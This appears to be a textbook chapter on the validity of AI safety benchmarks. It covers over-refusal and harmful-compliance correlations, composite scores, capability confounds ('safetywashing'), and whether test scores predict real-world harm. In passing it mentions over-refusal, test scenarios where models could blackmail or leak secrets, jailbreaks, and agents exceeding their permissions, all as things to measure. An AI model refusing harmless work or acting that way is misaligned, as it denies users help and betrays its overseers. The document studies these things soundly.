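Studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models, and *SSP-Bench* (2026) found one of 0.84 on its own tests. But in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, over-refusal was unrelated to harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models (a correlation of −0.03). Signal detection theory allows both results. The two refusal rates rise together if models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing, but the link weakens if they also differ widely in d′, their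 ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The 21 models did differ widely in this ability. Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B did each less than 1% of the time. Unreliable harm labels would also pull the correlation towards zero, and Cui and colleagues may have found a stronger correlation because their hard prompts were chosen based on refusals by leading models.

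### Should the components agree?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied what happens when a composite combines opposing refusal tests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely, but both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, so the mean of the three correlations is

(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) / 3 = −0.18

If the evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing more harmless requests, the mean correlation becomes

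(0.89 + 0.67 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.78

Aligning the signs stops the tests from cancelling each other out. By the formula for the variance of a mean, the composite's standard deviation doubles, from 0.46 to 0.92 if each test has a standard deviation of 1. A short test also estimates the composite much more accurately. With 25 adaptively chosen prompts, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Reversing the same benchmark also helped the average of all eight, raising the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random prompts.

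The reversed composite measures strictness well but safety poorly, because a model gains points by refusing harmless requests. In the signal detection example, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 would raise the composite from 0.61 to 0.82, and a program that refused everything would get a perfect score. By the usual standards of test construction, the reversed composite is still a much better scale than the unreversed one, because its parts correlate with each other and a few prompts are enough to reproduce its scores.

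The unreversed composite at least penalizes needless refusals. Its negative mean correlation would invalidate it if the three tests were meant to reflect one trait, but the parts of a formative total don't have to correlate. Counting harm tests and over-refusal tests two to one does need a justification, however. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights of any combined score. For refusals, two numbers would be enough, either the two rates or d′ and c.

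Adding more over-refusal tests won't necessarily balance the harm tests, because over-refusal tests may also rank models differently from one another. In *SSP-Bench*, the ranking of models on newly generated over-refusal prompts correlated at 0.78 with the OR-Bench ranking but slightly negatively with the XSTest ranking.

### Would the answer help anyone?

Scoring every reply as either a refusal or an answer leaves no category for some of the best replies, such as asking what the user intends, or declining the dangerous part of a request and helping with the rest. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six types, including clarification and safe help, and observed that standard evaluations often score clarifying questions as refusals. But their own calculation of d′ counts everything except a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model loses credit for responding to a dangerous request with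 safe alternatives.

An evaluator can instead ask what a user would gain from the reply. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* had its judge decide separately whether a reply refused the request and whether it contained "operationally useful harmful content". On 185 replies, a person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts mostly agreed with them about harmful content, with a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. A second automated judge agreed with the first on 95.2% of replies, but the kappa was only 0.67 because most replies were safe and the two judges would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance.

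*A Coin Flip for Safety* instead had labellers judge whether the model intended to comply, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. This is reasonable for measuring a model's readiness to help criminals, since a more capable version might get the code right, but a measure of actual damage should count only code that works. The paper cites research in which many apparently successful attacks produced invented or useless instructions. Usefulness is harder to score than refusal, however, because the judge has to know whether the instructions would work, and few people are qualified to assess that for the most dangerous subjects.

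### The case for refusal rates

Refusal rates take little effort to measure. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 using about ten adaptively chosen prompts, which is 97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmarks use. A developer can run such a test after every change to a model, while expert assessments of usefulness are likely to remain occasional.

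Refusal rates can also be repeatable. When the same team ran models on Do-Not-Answer again, a typical model's verdicts changed on 2.8% of the prompts, compared with 25% on TruthfulQA, which scores replies by their similarity to reference answers. An overall rate can be steadier than the verdicts behind it when some of the errors cancel out, as they did in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026). Three alternative judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of replies to harmful requests, yet one system's compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever judge the researchers used.

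Most importantly, refusal tests reveal gross failures. On OR-Bench's harmful prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.16% of the time. That order could be reversed only if the judge were wrong about at least about 15% of the two models' replies, with its errors consistently favouring Qwen. Even a single failure can be informative if the request is blunt enough. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo each refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. They include the test as a lower bound, since any model should pass it. Failing it reveals a problem that can be interpreted without a theory of measurement, although passing is little evidence of how a model handles disguised requests or determined attackers.

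## Can a safety composite be a capability score under another name?

A program that refuses everything can pass a test of harmful requests without understanding them, but a model needs knowledge and reasoning to pass tests of truthfulness or moral judgement. Each generation of models has more of both, so a developer could train a larger model, leave its safety training unchanged, and still report a better safety score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, and it measures how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

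### The 2024 study

Ren and colleagues collected models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardized them. They then calculated the first principal component of these scores. Model i's capability score is the weighted sum

Kᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where each z is a standardized benchmark score and the squared weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or 0.29. Mixtral 8x22B's capability score of 4.85 would then mean that it was 1.4 standard deviations above average across the twelve benchmarks. The component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

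The team then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
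| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Matching stated confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
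| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, so benchmarks near the cut-off are hard to classify. The interval for ETHICS, from about 0.63 to 0.92, lies entirely above the cut-off.

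Small choices in the design of a test can change its relationship to capability. Scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The correlation was 0.77 for questions where the passage supplies the missing information, because the task becomes reading comprehension. BBQ includes these questions only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, among others, has reported results on them as a safety metric.

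Calibration gives an even clearer example, because algebra explains the result. The Brier score, a common measure of how well stated confidence matches reality, has two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

averaged over levels of confidence, with lower scores better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The second term measures accuracy, so it is no surprise that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. Using only the first term reduced the correlation to 0.20.

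Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that do not improve with capability alone. They also recommend that developers claim a safety improvement only if it is larger than capability gains alone would bring. They add that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

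### Results from later models

The models in the 2024 study included Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other benchmarks of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. The main findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

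Their results also affect HELM Safety, which scores BBQ by its answer key. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model can pick the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly about what the passage implies, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes.

Wang and colleagues show how much such correlations depend on the choice of models. They measured capability by averaging standardized scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at −0.44 with good behaviour in fictional scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. When they added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks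 rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance, and neither set of results supports a fixed relationship between capability and safety.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on the metric chosen. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's activity are unsafe. Across 20 models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the study included nine models. The average of that share and the share of unsafe records it caught correlated at 0.71. A lenient model can clear harmless records without understanding them, but it has to understand a record to spot the danger in it.

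*PropensityBench* (2025) measured general capability by ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. Ren and colleagues had counted the same platform, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark, and found that it correlated with capability at 0.62. Similarly, Wang and colleagues use GPQA to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues counted it as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Some of the overlap between safety and capability therefore comes from which benchmarks researchers classify as safety benchmarks.

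### Three explanations for the same correlation

Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation means a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". That is one possible explanation, but there are at least two others. In these diagrams, an arrow means that one thing affects another:

- **Capability makes models safer:** capability → safety → test score
- **Effort raises both:** capability ← developer's effort → safety → test score
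- **The test rewards capability:** capability → test score ← safety

The first diagram is plausible for medical advice, since a model that can identify drug interactions is less likely to recommend a dangerous combination. The second would apply if the developers that train the most capable models also spend the most on safety, or if newer models benefit from both better hardware and more safety research. In the third, capability is a shared nuisance factor, because greater knowledge raises a model's score even if its behaviour outside the test is no safer.

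The three diagrams predict different results if researchers could raise capability alone:

| Explanation | Safety outside the test | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability makes models safer | Rises | Rises |
| Effort raises both | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The test rewards capability | Stays the same | Rises |

A practical version of this experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them identical safety training, and compare their test scores with their behaviour in realistic use. A leaderboard can't replace the experiment, because the models on it differ in size, data, safety training and age all at once. More than one explanation can also apply to the same benchmark.

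TruthfulQA correlates with capability at 0.70 even among base models. These models have not had the later training in which developers usually teach refusal and honesty, so that training can't fully explain the correlation. AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of the language test GLUE, with typos and misleading rewording. Across the same models, AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 0.66, while the corresponding parts of GLUE correlated at 0.62. These changes had hardly affected what the test measured, which supports the third explanation for AdvGLUE.

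*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average. The remaining correlation measures whether a model that is unusually good at MMLU in a particular language also resists attacks unusually well in that language. It was −0.03, so a better grasp of the language does not seem to be what makes a model resist attacks. But the subtraction also removes any benefit a model gets from being more capable in every language, so general capability could still explain the original correlation.

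Comparing models from the same developer also holds some of the safety effort constant. Wang and colleagues found six developers with at least four models each. Within developers, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with good behaviour in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 with resistance to jailbreaks, but the sign varied between developers. This is weak evidence against capability having a strong independent effect on either behaviour, because each developer supplied few models and some of them had similar capability scores.

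### What subtracting capability removes

A common statistical response is to predict each model's safety score from its capability and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Whether this helps depends on which causal diagram is right.

Let K be capability, S the target and X the test score, all with a variance of 1. Suppose the test measures the target perfectly, and capability makes models safer:

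S = 0.8K + 0.6U and X = S

where U is everything else that affects safety. The raw score correlates with the target at 1. Subtracting 0.8K leaves 0.6U, which correlates with the target at only 0.6, because the adjustment has removed the safety that came from capability.

Now suppose that capability and safety are unrelated, but the test rewards both:

X = 0.8K + 0.6S

The raw score correlates with the target at only 0.6, but subtracting 0.8K leaves 0.6S, which correlates with the target at 1. In both cases the test score correlates with capability at 0.8, so an analyst could not tell from that correlation whether the adjustment would ruin the measure or perfect it. If effort raised both capability and safety, and the two correlated at 0.8, the adjustment would do the same damage as in the first case.

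Adjusting for general capability would clearly be a mistake with WMDP. Its questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon, and its scores had some of the strongest correlations with capability in the 2024 study, between −0.81 and −0.88. Dangerous knowledge is itself a capability, so an evaluator who wants to know how much of it a model has should not subtract general knowledge first, even though the reasoning applied to ETHICS would make WMDP a capability test under another name. Ren and colleagues don't object to WMDP, because a developer can't improve its score merely by making the model more capable. They test whether a benchmark creates the right incentives, which is a separate question from whether it measures its target.

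An adjusted score can still be useful for testing whether a new training method improved safety more than capability alone would have. But a hospital choosing between two chatbots has no reason to adjust the scores, since its patients benefit from safe advice whether it comes from better knowledge or better safety training.

Adjusting for capability also depends on how well capability is measured. Wang and colleagues caution that MMLU and GPQA test knowledge but not planning or the use of software tools, so a safety score for agents may still reflect those skills after the adjustment.

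### Separating size from capability

The capability component may itself be largely a measure of scale. Among base models, Ren and colleagues found that it correlated with the amount of computation used in training at 0.97. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to separate a model's size from its capabilities, and both from the errors peculiar to each test. The *structured capabilities model* has two steps:

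f = w log n + u

x = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, and f is the model's set of latent capabilities. The coefficients w describe how much each capability grows with size. The term u is the part of the capabilities that size does not explain, so two models of the same size can have different capabilities. L contains the loadings, which describe how strongly each test score in x depends on each capability. The term e is error specific to each test, so models can have different scores even when their capabilities are the same.

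Kearns compares this with two existing approaches. A latent factor model includes the second equation but ignores size. An *observational scaling law* treats principal components as capabilities and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. It leaves out e, so if a model does badly on one test because of its answer format, the failure affects its estimated capabilities.

The thesis also allows for scores that flatten out near 100%. If c is the accuracy that guessing would achieve, the analysis uses

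log[(accuracy − c) / (1 − accuracy)]

up to a change of scale and starting point. On a test with five options, where c is 0.2, accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0 and 1.95.

Kearns fitted the factor models to results for 4,395 AI models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary linear factor model produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and partly tracked the AI models' size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general ability factor in earlier work is best explained as a stand-in for size.

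However, a factor model that used the transformed scores but ignored size produced almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better), but other measures of fit became slightly worse.

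To compare the structured model with scaling laws, Kearns held out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model predicted 12 of the 19 tasks better than the scaling law, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. About 70% of the structured model's average advantage came from a single task.

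None of the 19 tasks tests safety, so the thesis doesn't settle what safety benchmarks measure. Applied to safety scores, the same equations could show how strongly each safety factor is associated with model size, but not why, and Kearns makes no causal claim. A positive w could mean that larger models are safer because they understand more, or that developers put more safety work into them. The method also requires parameter counts, which the developers of leading closed models rarely publish.

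### How the Risk Index relates to capability

The 2024 study included close equivalents of two of the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. More capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.53 depending on the kind of bad behaviour scored. Calibration error correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.20, but that figure comes from MMLU, while the index uses the much harder Humanity's Last Exam.

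Two other comparisons are looser. The 2024 results closest to the index's agent test are for jailbreaks of chat models, where scores had correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43. The closest result to its virology test is WMDP's biosecurity score, which had a correlation of −0.88, but a knowledgeable model can do well on the virology test by refusing to answer.

On this evidence, a developer could not expect to improve its Risk Index score just by training a more capable model, and might make it worse. The index's launch results also suggest that capability doesn't determine the ranking. According to the Center for AI Safety, Gemini 3 Pro came first on capability and ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and was the safest model. The announcement did not include a correlation between the index and capability, although the Center's own researchers had recommended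 reporting one.

That correlation should cover each component as well as the average. Consider a composite of TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test, which correlate with capability at 0.81 and −0.67. If capability is the only thing connecting them, they correlate with each other at 0.81 × −0.67 = −0.54, and their average correlates with capability at

0.07 / √((1 − 0.54) / 2) = 0.15

If a composite averaged truthfulness and resistance to sycophancy, and models became both more truthful and more sycophantic as they became more capable, the average would barely move. The composite would look almost independent of capability even though both parts depend on it heavily.

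### When the score improves and the danger grows

A model's refusal rate can improve while the model becomes more dangerous. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, and 1% of its answers would work. Its successor answers 10, but 20% of those would work. The refusal rate rises from 96% to 99%, while the expected number of working answers rises from 0.4 to 2. Yu and colleagues make the same point with GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is far better at most tasks, but an evaluator might judge it less safe because of the harm its abilities make possible.

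Trends in dangerous capability suggest that this concern is more than theoretical. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes risk indices unrelated to the Center for AI Safety's. It reports that the highest score recorded so far rose in one year by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological risks. These figures track a running maximum, which can never fall, so they describe the riskiest models rather than typical ones.

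Low capability can also raise a safety score. AgentHarm scores an agent by how much of each harmful task it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang and colleagues note. Suppose one agent attempts every harmful task but completes only 20% of the work, which gives it a safety score of 0.80. Another refuses 70% of the tasks and completes 90% of the work on the rest, which gives it a score of 0.73. The first agent looks safer although it never refuses. If its developer made it as competent as the second, its score would fall to 0.10 without any change in its willingness to do harm. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 30% of GPQA's questions correctly, ranked first on AgentHarm. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the completion rate on attempted tasks would show whether a good score comes from refusing tasks or from failing at them.

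## How well do the scores predict behaviour and harm outside the test?

A model can score well on AgentHarm because it is incompetent rather than cautious. Comparing scores with what happens after release would show which ones are misleading. *Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts an outcome observed outside the test. For example, car insurers can measure the criterion validity of a driving exam by checking whether drivers with better marks have fewer crashes the following year. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found few that tie their scores to any outside reference. They name one notable exception, MEDFAIR, which links fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

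### Why harm is hard to use as a yardstick

Serious harms are rare. Suppose one chatbot causes serious harm in one of every million conversations and another does so in two of every million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would have to follow about 24 million conversations with each. An evaluator who followed a million conversations with one chatbot and saw no serious harm could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below three per million.

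Harm can also be delayed. Someone who learns a dangerous technique from a chatbot may not use it for years, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model. Other harms are never recorded, and differences in reporting can make a safer model look worse. For example, if one company reports 20% of the 100 serious incidents its model causes, and another reports 60% of the 50 its model causes, the published counts are 20 and 30.

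Studies of criterion validity use deployed models, which are a small and selective sample. Developers tend to hold back the models that do worst on their tests. If this halves the spread of scores, a correlation of −0.6 between safety score and harm among all candidate models shrinks to about −0.35 among the released ones. Developers may also add safeguards to a model that scores badly, which prevents some of the incidents that the score predicted. A weak correlation after release therefore does not prove that a test is useless.

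Total harm depends on how many people use a model as well as how it behaves. In the trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies to scenarios about suicide attempts 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The burden figures estimate exposure and do not count teenagers who came to harm.

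### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Evaluators use safety benchmarks the way medical researchers use *surrogate outcomes*, which are earlier results meant to stand in for the ones that matter. Researchers often measure these because a trial may need thousands of patients and several years to show whether a drug prevents deaths.

The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involves irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, and randomly assigned 1,498 of them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed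 the extra beats but probably also triggered fatal rhythms.

The statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for surrogates in 1989, the year in which the trial's organizers stopped giving patients these two drugs. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome. Besides being related to the outcome, the surrogate must satisfy

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The condition is that once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. A drug breaks this condition if it also affects survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate.

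In a small example of what can go wrong with an AI safeguard, the treatment is an output filter, the surrogate is passing a refusal test, and the outcome is a serious incident within a year.

| | Systems that pass | Incident rate if passed | Incident rate if failed | Overall incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| With filter | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

The filter helps systems pass, and in both rows the systems that pass have fewer incidents than those that fail. Yet the filter raises the overall incident rate from 4% to 6%, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. This could happen if businesses trusted filtered systems with more sensitive work. The test fails Prentice's criterion, because systems that pass have an incident rate of 2% without the filter and 5% with it, but an evaluator needs incident data to check the criterion.

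The paradox can occur without a second route. For example, a filter might raise the scores of 30 systems whose incidents don't depend on the score and lower the scores of 10 systems whose incidents do. The average score would improve while incidents increased.

One trial can't establish that a surrogate is dependable, so Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed in 2000 that researchers check across many trials whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. Evaluators could do the same across model releases by comparing each change in a test score with the change in behaviour after release.

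### Combining short-term proxies into an index

In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the *surrogate index*, which combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term outcome. A treatment may affect the outcome by several routes, and several measures together are more likely to capture them all than a single measure is. This is a strong theoretical argument for composites, but the index takes its weights from outcome data.

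The method combines two datasets. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures S, but ends before anyone can observe the outcome. The other contains the same measures and the long-term outcome Y, though it need not record the treatment. From the second dataset the analyst estimates the index, which is the expected outcome for each combination of short-term results:

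h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

The estimated long-term effect is the average of h(S) in the treated group minus its average in the control group. For example, suppose that records of earlier deployments give

incidents per million conversations = 2 + 0.1J + 0.5E

where J is the percentage of jailbreaks that succeed and E is the percentage of agent tasks in which the model exceeds its permissions. Researchers then give a monitoring tool to a random half of the businesses that use a model. Without the tool, J is 30 and E is 8, so the index is 9. With the tool, J is 20 and E is 6, and the index is 7. The researchers can estimate that the tool prevents two incidents per million conversations without waiting for the incidents.

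The index identifies the long-term effect under four assumptions:

- Random assignment, or something equivalent to it, makes the treated and control groups comparable.
- Once all the short-term measures are fixed, the treatment has no further relation to the outcome. This is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set.
- The short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.
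- The combinations of results in the experiment also occur in the outcome records.

The second assumption fails if staff read fewer conversations themselves once they have the tool. If that caused three extra incidents per million, the tool would produce a net increase of one per million instead of preventing two. The third assumption fails if the records come from chatbots but the experiment uses agents that can delete files. It can also fail once developers start training on the measures.

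Athey and her colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results were already known. Employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

HELM Safety and the Risk Index weight their tests equally and use no outcome data, so neither is a surrogate index. A buyer who uses either one to predict harm has to assume that two models with the same score cause the same harm on average, no matter who built them.

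### A laboratory trial and the written tests

Experiments can sometimes test a link in the chain from score to harm. The Risk Index includes its virology test partly because a capable model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such help works in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

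The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the group with models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone.

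Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore plausibly reduce successes by about a quarter or more than double them. They planned the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

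Results from written tests in the same period looked very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems that could be solved on paper or on a computer. Participants with models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

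The two ratios are not directly comparable, since answering a question correctly differs from completing a practical task. Still, someone relying on the written results would have expected a much larger benefit in the laboratory than the trial found. In drug-trial terms, access to a model greatly improved the surrogate, but its effect on the final outcome remains uncertain.

One explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and judgement that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Another is that novices don't use models effectively. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored the novices using them, so a benchmark that tests only the model can overstate how much the model helps a user.

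The models' advice was also worse than their benchmark scores suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks, focusing on a step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so 41% isn't a reliable estimate for everyone. But the result suggests lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle.

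Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The 2025 trial therefore can't show how much a current model would help a novice, or whether the written tests still overstate that help.

### Comparing tests with real conversations

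Developers can observe their chatbots' replies to users, which are far more common than serious harm. Another chapter of the Stanford textbook, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, distinguishes two ways a test can differ from deployment. In *covariate shift*, the mix of prompts differs but the model responds to each prompt in the same way. An evaluator can correct for this by reweighting the results, as Yu and colleagues did with topics from WildChat. In *concept drift*, which reweighting can't correct, the response to the same prompt changes, for example because the business that runs the chatbot has given it new instructions.

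*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most direct comparisons so far between test results and behaviour in real use. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used an automated grader to estimate how often each model misbehaved, then compared these rates with results from OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

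No fixed factor converts a failure rate on these tests into a rate in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the test prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, the grader flagged 13.7 replies per 100,000 for violence and 110.2 for sexual content. The test rate was therefore about 1,230 times the rate in real use for violence, but only 61 times for sexual content.

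Williams and colleagues published results for nine categories of disallowed content but did not calculate a composite. The table compares the plain mean of the nine test results with the sum of the nine rates in real use.

| Model | Mean failure rate on nine tests | Flags per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 195 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 274 |

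GPT-5.4 has the second-best mean on the tests but the most flags in use. Much of this discrepancy comes from sexual content, which has a ninth of the weight in the mean but accounts for 40% of GPT-5.4's flags. Without that category, GPT-5.1 is worst on both measures, though the best model still depends on the measure. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the people using ChatGPT may have changed between releases. Weighting by severity could also change either ranking. Even so, a buyer who chose the model with the best mean would not have got the one with the fewest flagged replies.

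The individual tests did little better at predicting changes. Over three releases, the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the tests predicted the direction in seven of them. That is about what chance would produce, although the 95% interval for the tests' accuracy runs from 25% to 81%. Three of the six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on that test, so the test showed no change, while the rate in use went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8, and then to 4.6 per 100,000.

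Williams and colleagues propose *deployment simulation* as an alternative. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove the last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often the grader flags it. The method predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

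The 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For the 27 combinations of disallowed content and release, assuming that the previous model's rate would continue gives a correlation of about 0.83, compared with about 0.89 for the simulation. In a preregistered test for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this assumption overall. It did beat forecasts based on the prompt tests (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

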